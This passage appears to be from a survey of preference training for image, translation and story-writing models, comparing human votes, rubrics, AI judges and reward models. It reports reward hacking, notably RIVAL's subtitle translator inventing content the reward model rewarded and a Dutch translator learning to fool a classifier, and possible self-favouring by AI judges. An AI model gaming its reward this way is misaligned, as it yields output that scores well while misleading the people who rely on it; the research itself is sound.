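Krea assesses prompt-following with a checklist for each request, as Ban and colleagues do. It added the reward for structure because, when trained with rewards only for aesthetics and prompt-following, the model learned to make pictures that looked convincing at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. People saw these errors at once, but general-purpose AI judges often missed them, so Krea trained a separate model to find them.

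Krea deals with GRPO's problem of equal scores by using a training prompt less, or dropping it, when the scores within its group of rollouts barely vary.

The reinforcement learning stage has some of the same effect as guidance, an older technique that most diffusion models use to strengthen the prompt's influence on the picture during generation. Krea turned guidance off during this stage, and pictures made without it soon came much closer to the quality of guided ones. Users can still turn it on for a further improvement. A before-and-after comparison would therefore need to use each version's best guidance setting. Otherwise, the measured gain from preference training could include improvement that was already available through guidance.

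Many users type only a few words, so Krea uses similar rewards to train a language model that expands short prompts into detailed descriptions, with an extra reward for diversity. This expansion makes the finished product harder to evaluate, because a better picture may come from a better description rather than a better image model.

### What voters have said about Krea 2

According to Krea's *Release Notes*, Krea 2 ranked sixth in the world when it first appeared on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, which ranks models using blind comparisons by users. By late September 2026, the large version was 24th with 1026 points, though 14 of the 23 models above it had come out since its release in May.

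Krea's previous model, from June 2025, had 819 points. Voters would prefer Krea 2 to it about 77% of the time. The votes can't show how much of the improvement came from training on human preferences, because Krea 2 also has new training data and a new architecture.

Krea calls Krea 2 the most aesthetic open image model available. Votes give this claim mixed support. On Artificial Analysis, the large version was 15 points ahead of Ideogram-4, but Krea's two entries on Arena in June were 83 and 103 points behind Ideogram-4. Arena's art category is more relevant to the claim. In late November, the fast open version, Krea 2 Turbo, had 1139 points there, while the leader had 1422. The best open model in the category was Qwen-Image-2.1, released in September. Krea 2 Turbo is cheap, though, and no model at its price or below scored higher.

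Krea's report contains no blind vote comparing the generator's images from before and after its preference and reinforcement learning stages. Krea has released Raw, an early checkpoint that went through neither stage, so outsiders could run part of this test. Comparing Raw with Turbo would not isolate the effect of those stages, because Krea also compressed Turbo to make an image in 8 steps instead of the 52 it recommends for Raw.

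## How far has this improved translation style?

A translation can be accurate and still read badly. Accuracy means keeping what the original states and adding nothing to it. Style covers register (how formal the wording is), sentence rhythm and the choice of idioms. Good style also avoids translationese, the stiff wording that comes from following the source language too closely.

*Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model translates into Chinese an English sentence saying that running a marathon "was a piece of cake" for a woman after years of practice. Before preference training, the model wrote that it was as easy as eating cake. Afterwards, it used a natural-sounding Chinese idiom about a small dish of food. A Chinese reader would learn the same fact from both versions.

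### How little style counts in overall scores

Most scores for translation quality mix accuracy and style, and accuracy usually dominates. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in news articles translated by people and by machines. When major errors were given five times the weight of minor ones, as is usual, mistranslations accounted for 53% of the penalty points in the English-to-German machine translations and awkward style for 12%. The professionals rated 27% of mistranslations as major errors, but under 5% of awkward phrases. A translation model could therefore improve its score a lot without writing any better.

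The machine translations received about four times as many penalty points for mistranslation as the human ones, and twice as many for awkward style. But the human translations received nearly three times as many for additions. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the translators sometimes added words the source didn't support to make the text more fluent. Rewarding style alone could teach a model to do the same, so several of the systems below also reward accuracy.

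### Star ratings, search queries and students

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes the first attempt to train a translation model on feedback from real users. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish and let shoppers rate each translation from one to five stars, which produced 148,000 ratings of about 69,000 titles.

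Shoppers' star ratings of the translated product titles were too unreliable to train on. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). One translated title for bean seeds got one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the annotators. Shoppers may have been rating the product, its photo or the whole purchase rather than the translation. However, the annotators barely agreed with each other either, and most product titles are strings of keywords with little style to judge.

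Search queries worked better. If a shopper typed *candado bicicleta* (bicycle lock) and clicked on a product, the training rewarded words in the translated title that also appeared in the query. So it favoured *candado* over *cerradura*, another Spanish word for a lock. The query showed which word the shopper would use, even though they hadn't judged any translation. Training on this signal improved both the match with shoppers' queries and the BLEU score for word overlap.

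A second experiment that year used more careful raters. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen of them rated 800 translated sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the same translations in pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Adjusting for how harsh each student was raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28.

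The ratings also produced a better reward model than the comparisons did, judged by how closely its scores tracked the translations' similarity to human references. Training the translation model on the rating-based rewards raised its BLEU score by more than one point out of 100, a good result from 800 translations. But BLEU measures word overlap, so it can't show whether the style improved.

### Learning from published translations

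Xu and colleagues trained a reward model without collecting preference judgements. They assumed that a professional's published translation is better than their own model's version of the same text, so the reward model learned to score the professional's version higher. Their data included 60,000 paragraphs from books available in both English and Chinese. They then used this reward to train the translation model, with a KL penalty.

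Bilingual speakers compared the model's translations from before and after this training. For one direction between English and Chinese, they preferred the new version in 56% of comparisons on one test set and the old one in 26%, with the rest tied. On a second test set, the split was only 38% to 32%. GPT-4 also judged the translations, but its preference for the new version was stronger on the second set, at 61.5% to 33.8%, than on the first.

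The researchers also trained a model on United Nations documents in several languages, but two automatic evaluations disagreed on whether the French improved. GPT-4's judgements favoured the old version by 51% to 43%, while scores from COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings of translations, favoured the new one by 54% to 42%.

This method assumes that the human translation is better, which becomes less reliable as machine translation improves. For the passages that Ferstler and colleagues tested, labelling every human version the winner would have contradicted the readers about a third of the time. The share was probably lower for Xu and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model was much weaker than the pipeline that produced the translations those readers saw.

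In *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation*, Lai, Ploeger and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to translating English novels and other books into Dutch. They trained three classifiers to tell apart human translations, machine translations and books originally written in Dutch. During training, the reward was an average of one classifier's score and COMET's, of a kind that stays low unless both are high. If either score fell below a threshold, the reward was zero.

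The classifier that distinguished human from machine translations worked best. With it, the model's score for varied vocabulary rose from 90.4 to 93.3, closing about half the gap to the human translators' 96.0. Accuracy stayed about the same on two metrics that were not used in the reward. The translation of "general clean-mindedness" changed from the Dutch equivalent of "overall beauty" to that of "general cleanliness", which is closer to the meaning, though the human translator's "general mental purity" is closer still.

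Varied vocabulary is only a small part of style, and the researchers did no large-scale test with readers. Another experiment shows why such a test would matter. The main method combined reinforcement learning with ordinary training on human translations. When the researchers removed the ordinary training, the classifier labelled 52% of the model's sentences as human, up from 33%, but translation accuracy and several measures of vocabulary fell. The model had become better at passing the classifier without writing more natural Dutch.

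### Professional linguists and indirect preferences

Professional linguists supplied some of the preference data used to train *TOWER+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), a set of models from the translation company Unbabel. Some of the linguists' data were edits to translations by an earlier Tower model, with each edited version counted as better than the original. The rest were direct comparisons of alternative translations.

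An edited draft shares most of its words with the original, so comparing the two shows fairly precisely which words mattered. But an editor may leave a dull sentence alone if nothing in it is wrong, so edits probably teach a model more about avoiding faults than about writing well.

For the remaining translation pairs, the team generated 24 translations of each text and used COMET to pick the best and worst. This method scores each candidate by how well it matches the others, so it probably works against unusual but inspired wording. A second metric and a language model then had to confirm the order. DPO on these data improved translation little or not at all. The team got better results from WPO, a variant that gives more weight to pairs the current model is likely to produce.

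Rei and colleagues then used GRPO, partly to teach the models to follow instructions while translating, such as converting dates to a given format. They also rewarded the models for identifying the better of two translations from the earlier preference data. They measured translation quality with automatic metrics, mainly a version of COMET. The linguists' preferences may well have improved the style, but these results can't show whether readers would notice any improvement.

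COMET gives a translation model an indirect preference signal. People rated some translations, COMET learned to predict their ratings, and the translation model learns from those predictions. COMET works much like a reward model, except that its raters judged overall quality, usually of texts and translations unlike those used to train the translation model.

*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) aimed to teach a language model when context helps. The model translated each sentence twice with the preceding text and twice without it, and translations with higher COMET scores were treated as better. When an 8-billion-parameter model translated without context, its average COMET score across six target languages rose from 86.4 to 87.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 88.0 with preference training.

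The study used COMET both to pick the winners and as the main test, so some of that last gain may come from learning to score well on COMET. The study also wasn't about style. Better use of context could help a translator keep a character's voice consistent, but an average COMET score wouldn't show this.

### AI judges and literary translation

*DeepTrans* (Wang, Meng and Zhou, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate literary sentences from English into Chinese. Most of the sentences contained metaphors or similes, which often sound odd when translated word for word. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, scored each translation out of 100. Its instructions described five levels of quality, from awkward text with serious errors to a fluent, natural translation that fully conveys the meaning. The reward also depended on how carefully the model had analysed the sentence before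 translating it.

Five people fluent in both languages then picked the best and worst of four models' translations for 200 sentences from each of three test sets. The table shows how often they chose each model as best, minus how often they chose it as worst, on the main test set.

| Model | Fluency | Accuracy | Literary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrans before reinforcement learning | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.27 |
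| DeepTrans after reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| DRT-14B, an earlier literary translation model | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on literary translations | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.11 |

The results were similar for sentences from O. Henry's stories and Samantha Harvey's novel *Orbital*. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve literary style as people see it, even though the judge was told mainly to look for fluent, natural and accurate Chinese. The evaluators agreed well with one another, and slightly more about literary quality than about fluency or accuracy. But they judged sentences, so the results tell us little about rhythm or voice over a chapter, and they did not compare any of the four models with a human translator.

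DeepSeek-V3's preferences also affected the style in a way the researchers hadn't intended. Halfway through training, the translation model began to write like classical Chinese literature, using words that are uncommon in modern Chinese, but it had stopped by the end. In a variant where the judge gave marks out of three instead of 100, the classical style became stronger as training continued. Wang and colleagues think a coarse scale hides small improvements, which makes it harder for the model to move away from a style that already scores well.

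*Better Literary Translation*, the project that combined a learned reward with BLEU, used AI preferences differently. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model translated each sentence, criticised the result and revised it over several rounds. One set of instructions concentrated on fluency and another on literary effect. The same model scored every version, and the differences in score provided about 180,000 preference pairs for training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 marked the final translations out of 100.

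| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Claude's average mark |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 65.74 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 63.39 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with the learned reward | 64.48 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with BLEU | 65.49 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with both | 67.25 |

GRPO with both rewards raised the score by 1.51 points, while DPO lowered it by 2.35. The researchers attribute the difference to GRPO training on new translations that the model produces, and to the stability of training a separate reward model. DPO learned from fixed pairs written by a different, much larger model.

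The learned reward also made the translations worse when used without BLEU, a crude check against a reference translation. The reward model picked the higher-scoring translation in 72% of held-out pairs, but in only about 68% of those with close scores, which made up most of the set. BLEU alone also did slightly worse than fine-tuning, so the gain depended on combining it with the rough reward model.

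Four AI judges, and no people, ranked six models on these translations. The judges agreed on 88.9% of the pairwise rankings but disagreed about which model was best. Two judges, one of them the Qwen model that had scored the training data for the project's own 14-billion-parameter model, chose that model. The other two, both Claude models, chose Kimi K2, a large general-purpose model.

As the judge, Claude Opus 4.5 gave DeepTrans's translations 61 points, Kimi K2's 72 and its own 73. It may have favoured its own work, but the gap between the other two scores suggests that a large general model can write better literary translations than a small one trained specially for the task.

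### Subtitles with invented content

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English. Their preference data always ranked translations by OpenAI's larger GPT-4o above Qwen's. The reward model learned to tell the two apart with 99.5% accuracy.

This accuracy was misleading. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model began to add content that wasn't in the source, and the reward model gave these translations high scores. The reward kept rising, but the translations were worse than those of a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o. The reward model had been trained only on the smaller model's original mistakes, so it couldn't detect new ones. The reported training settings also had no KL penalty, which may have made it easier for the smaller model to drift towards translations unlike those the reward model was trained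 on.

The researchers' remedy is adversarial training, in which the reward model and the translation model take turns to improve.

1. The current translation model translates a set of subtitles.
2. The reward model trains to score GPT-4o's versions above these new translations and some from earlier rounds.
3. The translation model trains to get higher scores from the updated reward model.
4. The cycle starts again with the improved translation model.

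If the model learns to invent a joke, the joke appears among the losing translations in the next round, and the reward model can learn to penalise it. GPT-4o scored the translations out of 4, giving the original model an average of 3.13 and the imitation model 3.46. The adversarially trained model averaged 3.26 after one round, 3.68 after two and 3.53 after three. In a separate experiment on standard translation tests, the team had the reward model also predict BLEU scores, and the results kept improving through the third round.

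After two rounds, the score for consistent style had risen from 3.48 to 3.89, and accuracy had risen more, from 2.52 to 3.28. GPT-4o wrote the winning translations and also graded the results, giving its own work a perfect 4.00. Three people scored a set of translations as a check, and their average scores were close to GPT-4o's. This makes the results more believable, but the model was still learning to write like GPT-4o rather than to satisfy viewers.

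### Who can judge style?

Freitag and colleagues found that the choice of raters can reverse a verdict on style. Linguists had made one of their English-to-German translations deliberately free by paraphrasing an existing human translation as much as possible, with synonyms and different sentence structures. Three groups of raters scored it alongside two ordinary human translations and seven machine translations. One group had rated the translations for WMT, an annual machine translation competition.

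| Raters | Rank of the two ordinary human translations | Rank of the free translation |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's researchers and translators | 1st and 4th | 10th |
| Crowd workers | 1st and 2nd | 5th |
| Professional translators | 1st and 2nd | 3rd |

The professionals preferred the free translation to every machine translation, while WMT's raters put it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that less expert raters favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. Crowd workers ranked the free translation fifth using the same scale from 0 to 6 as the professionals, so the scale can't explain their disagreement. But the crowd's ranking means little by itself, because their average scores for all ten translations lay within half a point of each other, while the professionals' covered almost two points.

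For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked both human translations at the top. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) cites earlier research in which crowd workers accepted subtle translation errors more readily than professionals did. It also reports that crowd workers made two thirds of the judgements in WMT's 2019 evaluation, and that fewer than half of those came from workers who had passed quality control.

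This also matters for training, because much of COMET's training data came from WMT ratings. If the raters marked down free translations, the metric could pass that bias on to any model trained with it. But most of the metrics that Freitag and colleagues tested agreed with the professionals better than WMT's raters did, so metrics don't simply reproduce the raters' mistakes. They did worse with human translations. For English-to-German, their average correlation with the professionals' ranking was 0.64 on machine translations alone, but it fell to 0.12 when the researchers added human translations.

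Professionals don't share a standard of style either. Among the six who marked errors in the German translations, one used the "awkward" label more than the others and another hardly used it. A developer who hired only one of them would get a quite different reward for style depending on which one they hired.

These studies used news, and Kreutzer and colleagues' students judged talks, so the results are only a rough guide to fiction. Only someone who knows both languages can check a novel's translation for accuracy. But most of its readers will never see the original, and they may be better placed than a translator to judge whether the book is a pleasure to read.

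### How much of the evidence concerns human taste

| System | Source of the preferences | Test by people |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | published translations, assumed better than the model's | bilingual speakers compared old and new versions |
| Lai and colleagues | classifiers and COMET | none on a large scale |
| TOWER+ | professional linguists, COMET and other models | none; automatic metrics |
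| RIVAL | GPT-4o's translations, assumed better than the model's | three people checked GPT-4o's marks |
| DeepTrans | DeepSeek-V3's marks | five bilingual evaluators chose the best and worst |
| *Better Literary Translation* | a Qwen model's marks | none; AI judges |
| Cross-Preference Learning | COMET | none; automatic metrics |

Only Xu and colleagues and the DeepTrans team had people compare translations from before and after reinforcement learning, and only the DeepTrans team asked about literary quality separately. Their results make it likely that reinforcement learning can improve style in short texts. The other gains are mostly in automatic scores, which are weak evidence about literary style because the metrics matched readers' choices poorly in the study by Ferstler and colleagues.

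TOWER+ is the only system in the table that learned from people's direct choices between translations, and its developers tested the translations with metrics. None of the seven teams trained a model on readers' choices between literary translations and then asked other readers whether the model's prose had improved.

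## Can written criteria or an AI judge replace human votes?

DeepTrans, the literary translation system, learned from an AI judge's scores instead of human votes. The judge followed a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria.

A rubric can be very short. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a Gemini model reads two stories written for the same prompt and picks the better one based on "fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension, and narrative substance". Its choices are the reward for reinforcement learning.

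*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer rubric to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open language model, to write short stories. The judge is Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, which scores each item in the rubric and cites evidence from the story. A story can earn up to 100 points for six strengths, such as pacing, character and a distinctive voice, and lose up to 151 for ten faults, such as clichés, weak dialogue and over-explanation. The judge can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the rubric leaves out. The total, adjusted for repetition and wrong length, is the reward in GRPO.

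The judge cost about $60 for a whole training run, or less than a cent per story, while the readers hired by Ferstler and colleagues cost roughly $5 per passage. Renting the processors cost about $400.

A rubric is also easier to inspect than a trained reward model. If the policy writes good dialogue but dull endings, developers may see this in the scores for each criterion. They can then reword a criterion or add one, as Rajendhran and colleagues did when the prose became overwrought, and retrain only the policy, without collecting new votes.

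A rubric rewards only the qualities its writer thought to include. Vague criteria such as "imagery" partly avoid this problem, because the AI judge has to apply its own standard for good imagery. But that standard comes from the judge's training, and readers may not share it.

### Rubrics for reports and for stories

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI judges agreed with human experts about which of two long texts was better. They ran each judge with and without a rubric.

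| Judge | Research reports, no rubric | Research reports, rubric | Creative writing, no rubric | Creative writing, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 71% | 53% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 72% | 58% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60% | 71% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3-Max | 55% | 71% | 59% | 59% |

The rubric made every judge in the table much better at assessing research reports, but only GPT-5.2 improved on creative writing. This contrast may be a little exaggerated, because some of the gain on reports may come from finer scoring that produced fewer ties. The judges scored each report separately, and a tie counted as a mistake unless the experts had also tied the two reports.

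The creative writing pairs come from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a ByteDance project. Trained annotators scored pieces from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect, and the team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner. The team also discarded pieces with serious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so a judge can't do well just by spotting mistakes or comparing lengths.

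Newer AI judges or a better rubric may do better. Chen and colleagues tested only one set of criteria, so their results don't show how well the best possible set would do.

### How much of a preference fits into words

Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors of real-world verdicts: programs alone, programs plus written criteria, and a full model trained directly on the texts. Their October 2026 Stanford study covers 42 prediction tasks in seven fields and uses 317 million judgements. People had already made these judgements for their own reasons, so the data show how people choose when no researcher is asking, but they also reflect accidents such as the time of day someone posted a story.

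The full model, the open language model Llama-3.1-8B, also receives the scores on the written criteria. Four automatic search methods proposed those criteria. In one method, a language model repeatedly receives texts that the current criteria misjudge and proposes new criteria to explain the verdicts. The team turned each proposal into both a program and an instruction for the judge, then kept the most useful ones.

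One task was to predict upvotes on WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in reply to a prompt. The best programs included a rough check of the plot's shape, based on paragraph breaks and how the action builds. The best written criteria included "no stumbles read aloud" and "micro-tension keeps pages turning".

The study scores each predictor by its AUC, short for area under the curve. This is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen popular story than to a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. The articulability gap is then:

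AUC of the full model − AUC of the programs and written criteria together

| Predictor of story upvotes | AUC |
|---|---|
| 8 programs and written criteria | 0.607 |
| 144 programs and written criteria | 0.665 |
| Estimated limit with ever more criteria | 0.668 |
| Full model, before correction | 0.79 |
| Full model, estimated limit after correction | 0.73 |

The correction is for spurious cues, which predict upvotes without making a story better. For example, if horror prompts attract both first-person stories and more upvotes, a model could wrongly learn to favour the first person. The team looked for such cues in several ways, including testing whether the model could still predict the result from scrambled text. They also planted false cues, such as a footnote mark that appeared mostly on winning jokes, and their tests caught all of them.

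After the correction, the gap for stories is about 0.06. Spangher and colleagues also say that written criteria miss 34% to 43% of what the full model predicts beyond guessing. But the 43% figure matches the uncorrected AUC of 0.79, and the two limits in the table imply about 27%. Even the full model, with an AUC of 0.73, puts more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

### Could a better rubric close the gap?

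The search may have missed important criteria. Ecologists can estimate how many animals they haven't caught from how many of their latest catches are new, and the team used the same idea to estimate how high the score could go with more criteria. New proposals had almost stopped improving the score by the end, so the estimated limit is very close to the score already reached.

The judge may also have misunderstood the criteria or not been capable enough. The team estimates that ideal wording would add at most 0.05 in any task and an ideal judge at most 0.031. The written criteria reportedly stayed below the full model in every case. But the corrected gap for stories is only about 0.06, so this part of the argument leaves little room for error.

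Six other ways of combining the criteria gave no improvement, which suggests that the criteria lack necessary information, not that the predictor combines them badly. The criteria also couldn't reproduce the full model's scores, with a correlation of only 0.56. Building separate predictors for different kinds of story didn't help either, though it should have if fans of different genres wanted opposite things.

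To see what the criteria were missing, two annotators read texts that the full model scored highly and the rubric didn't. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name in a rubric, but it is hard to define what makes an idea new. A judge that reads one story by itself can't tell whether the same twist has already appeared on the forum many times, whereas the full model has trained on tens of thousands of the forum's stories.

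### Editors and crowds

Expert preferences were easier to put into words than crowd preferences. In creative writing, the articulability gap disappeared in predicting which stories appeared on best-of lists. Among academic papers, written criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision.

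Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that some knowledge belongs to a group and people acquire it by taking part. A simpler explanation may be that editors and juries often work to stated standards that a rubric can copy. Expert picks were also often the hardest for any method to predict, so a small gap sometimes means only that the full model learned little.

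The finding suggests that a developer's rubric could match one magazine's taste fairly well, but its readers' taste less well.

### From predicting votes to training a writer

The team also tested how well each method chose among answers to the same prompt, as a reward model must. With groups of human-written stories, the full model was 6 percentage points more likely than the rubric to pick a story that readers had favoured (95% interval 1 to 11 points). When the two picked different stories, the full model was right about 1.5 times as often as the rubric.

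The researchers then had three language models write stories in six ways for each prompt, and added some written by humans. For a prompt about a necromancer, the rubric gave its highest score to a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, which had top marks for rising tension and payoff and none for voice. The full model scored a first-person account with no dialogue highest, and that story had top marks for voice and none for rising tension or payoff. Across 7,236 generated stories, the rubric gave higher scores for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave higher scores for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

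On average, the rubric ranked the full model's top story higher than the full model ranked the rubric's top story. This suggests that choosing stories by rubric loses some of the preferences that the written criteria don't capture, while choosing with the full model keeps most of those they do. But no people judged these stories, so the test can't show which top stories were better.

The study also doesn't train a policy. A better predictor isn't necessarily a better reward, because a policy can exploit the predictor's errors. Before correction, some of the full model's accuracy came from spurious cues, and a policy could learn to produce those cues instead of better stories.

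### Reward models that learn from readers

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on upvotes from the same Reddit forum. They paired stories that answered the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as the winner. Early posts have longer to collect upvotes, so the team kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the winner needed a clear lead. Winners also tended to be longer, so the team removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

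A Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed with 78% of the test votes. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with 73%, and small open models agreed with 56% to 60%. Careful filtering mattered more than the number of votes. A small reward model levelled off at 65% when it was trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without considering posting times. With 1.03 million pairs chosen by considering posting time but not length, it reached 70% but strongly favoured longer stories.

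The reward model's advantage over prompted judges carried over only weakly to new stories. The team generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked 46 online workers to compare the story the reward model rated highest with the one it rated lowest. The workers chose the highest-rated story 57% of the time and the lowest-rated one 41%. That margin is small for the supposed best and worst of 64 stories, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

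*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave models the harder task of picking the best of four stories. Several existing reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The best prompted judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. The team's own reward model, StoryReward, scored 75.0%, up from 53.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model it started from.

Few of StoryReward's 100,000 training pairs record a reader's choice. About 6,000 use readership figures from Douban, a Chinese website. Another 30,000 pair a human story with an AI rewrite that deliberately makes something worse, such as the ending. In about half of all the pairs, an AI model picked the winner. AI models also proposed most of the answers in the four-story test, and people then checked those answers. StoryReward may therefore have learned partly to agree with other AI judges.

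In a separate test that used only human judgements, annotators ranked 16 generated stories for each of about 100 prompts, and the researchers compared the stories that different reward models would select. StoryReward picked the worse story in fewer than 30% of cases.

Xia and colleagues also found that existing reward models do much worse when the right answer is a human story and the alternatives come from AI models. If a judge scores AI prose higher than human prose, training a model on its scores could make the model write less like a human. However, these comparisons always treated the human story as the right answer, so a judge that chose an AI story would be marked wrong even if that story was better.

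### Does it help to reason before choosing?

A generative reward model writes an analysis of the stories before judging them. The evidence for this approach is mixed, though it seems well suited to fiction, where critics normally give reasons.

| Study | Whose choices it predicts | Scores or verdicts without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit users | 78% | 72% |
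| *Rewarding Creativity* | professional screenwriters | 54% | 68% |
| *Beyond Correctness*, English texts | trained annotators | 47% to 63% | 57% to 82% |

The amount of human data may explain part of the difference. Fein and colleagues used nearly 44,000 votes, enough for a plain scorer to learn a lot. *Rewarding Creativity*, an Alibaba project, used just over 4,000 choices by screenwriters, plus labels from AI models. A model that reasons can use what it learned about stories in earlier training, which should matter more when votes are scarce.

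The two teams also taught reasoning differently. The LitBench model imitated explanations written by GPT-4.1. The Alibaba team also started with imitation, using analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but kept only about 1,400 whose verdicts matched the screenwriter's regardless of which story came first. The team then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This raised the accuracy of its largest model from 63.1% to 68.3%, probably because it discouraged analyses that sounded sensible but favoured the wrong story.

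The results in *Beyond Correctness* are weaker evidence for reasoning than they look. None of the plain scorers was trained on the project's own comparisons, and one was built for mathematics. Two of them also have almost identical published figures in every English genre, which looks like a copying error. Only one reasoning model scored 82%, while the other two scored 57% and 63%. General-purpose judges that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than ordinary ones.

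In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in which a model first writes criteria for the particular request. The criteria for a wedding message include warmth, brevity and suitability for the occasion, while those for a scary story might include atmosphere and a plot twist. The reward model then uses the criteria to choose between two texts. Training on the LitBench votes and 6,000 comparisons of greetings raised the 8-billion-parameter model's LitBench score from 68.8% to 80.7%, slightly above the earlier 78%, so the votes contributed substantially to its ability to judge stories.

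### What readers thought of the trained writers

The Alibaba team used its reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter story writer with GRPO. GRPO needs a score for each story, but the reward model only compares two stories at a time. The team picked one story from each group at random and compared the others with it, scoring each winner +1 and each loser −1.

Annotators compared the results on 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained writing model to its earlier version, which had only been trained to imitate published novels, in 72% of cases and the earlier version in 18%. They also preferred it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading general model when the comparison was planned, by 59% to 25%. The trained model won 63% of comparisons against a version trained by the same method with a Bradley-Terry reward. This supports the more accurate reward model, though the Bradley-Terry one was unusually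 weak. The comparison with Gemini is weaker evidence about the reward, because the writing model had also been trained on about 30 billion extra tokens of story-related text.

Rajendhran and colleagues used their rubric without any human votes, but they did add a published human story to each GRPO group as a sixth member, to keep the group's scores from becoming too similar to learn from. The human story usually scored well, so training made the model more likely to write in that way. Adding these stories made only a modest difference. On the same rubric, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the original model averaged 18.5 points, the version trained without human stories in the groups 49.7, and the version trained with them 52.1. Training the model simply to imitate the same stories gave a score of −60.6, far below the original model.

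Two readers then rated 60 outputs without knowing which model had written them. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with the original (95% interval, 55% to 80%). Against Qwen3.5-27B, a model three times its size, it won 51.2%, which is effectively a tie.

The AI judges gave more favourable results than the human readers did. Gemini 3 Flash, which had supplied the training reward, put the trained model 134 Elo points above Qwen3.5-27B, a win rate of about 68%. The human test was small and used different prompts, but a model trained on one judge's scores is likely to do better with that judge than with readers. GPT-5.4 gave its own stories an average of 72.4 points and the published human stories 68.7.

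In their comments, readers said they liked the trained model's voice and the way it committed to an idea, but found the language heavy and sometimes lost track of events. One said that many of the puns in a story about a synthesiser enthusiast fell flat and felt "try hard". The scores don't seem to reflect these faults, even though the rubric deducts points for overwrought language and incoherence, so the main problem was that the judge applied the criteria too gently.

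Wei and colleagues report no test with readers. Their 8-billion-parameter writing model improved from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100 on a general writing benchmark, but an AI critic assigned the scores, and much of the benchmark covers subjects such as business and law.

### What each signal is good for

A rubric works best for requirements and faults that people can name, such as a missing character, a contradictory plot or a stock phrase. It is useful at the start of a project, when no one has collected votes and most outputs still have obvious problems. It also suits a client or editor who can explain what they want.

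Human votes are more useful when all the outputs meet the written standard and differ mainly in rhythm, voice or freshness. A reward model then needs enough votes to learn from, and the LitBench results show that carelessly chosen votes can train it to score stories on length instead of quality.

Written criteria and AI judges can also be combined with human votes. The reward models in *Rewarding Creativity* and *UniCreative* write out their reasons or criteria, but they learned from human choices which ones should decide the verdict. Developers of image models have instead added checklist rewards to a score fitted to votes. A developer with only a few hundred votes could train on a rubric and save the votes for testing the result, because an AI judge may prefer one writer over another much more strongly than readers do.

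## Why can quality fall while the reward score rises?

A reward model learns from a limited range of outputs, such as pictures from the image generators available when people made the comparisons, or stories from one forum. Its scores are most reliable for work of that kind. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy toward whatever the reward model scores more highly, until the policy produces outputs unlike any that people compared. If the reward model overrates some unfamiliar kind of picture, the policy may well end up making it.

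Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the reward model's score after real quality has stopped improving. It often involves reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through features that people don't value. For example, RIVAL's subtitle translator gained reward by adding content that wasn't in the source.

### Why random errors are not enough to explain it

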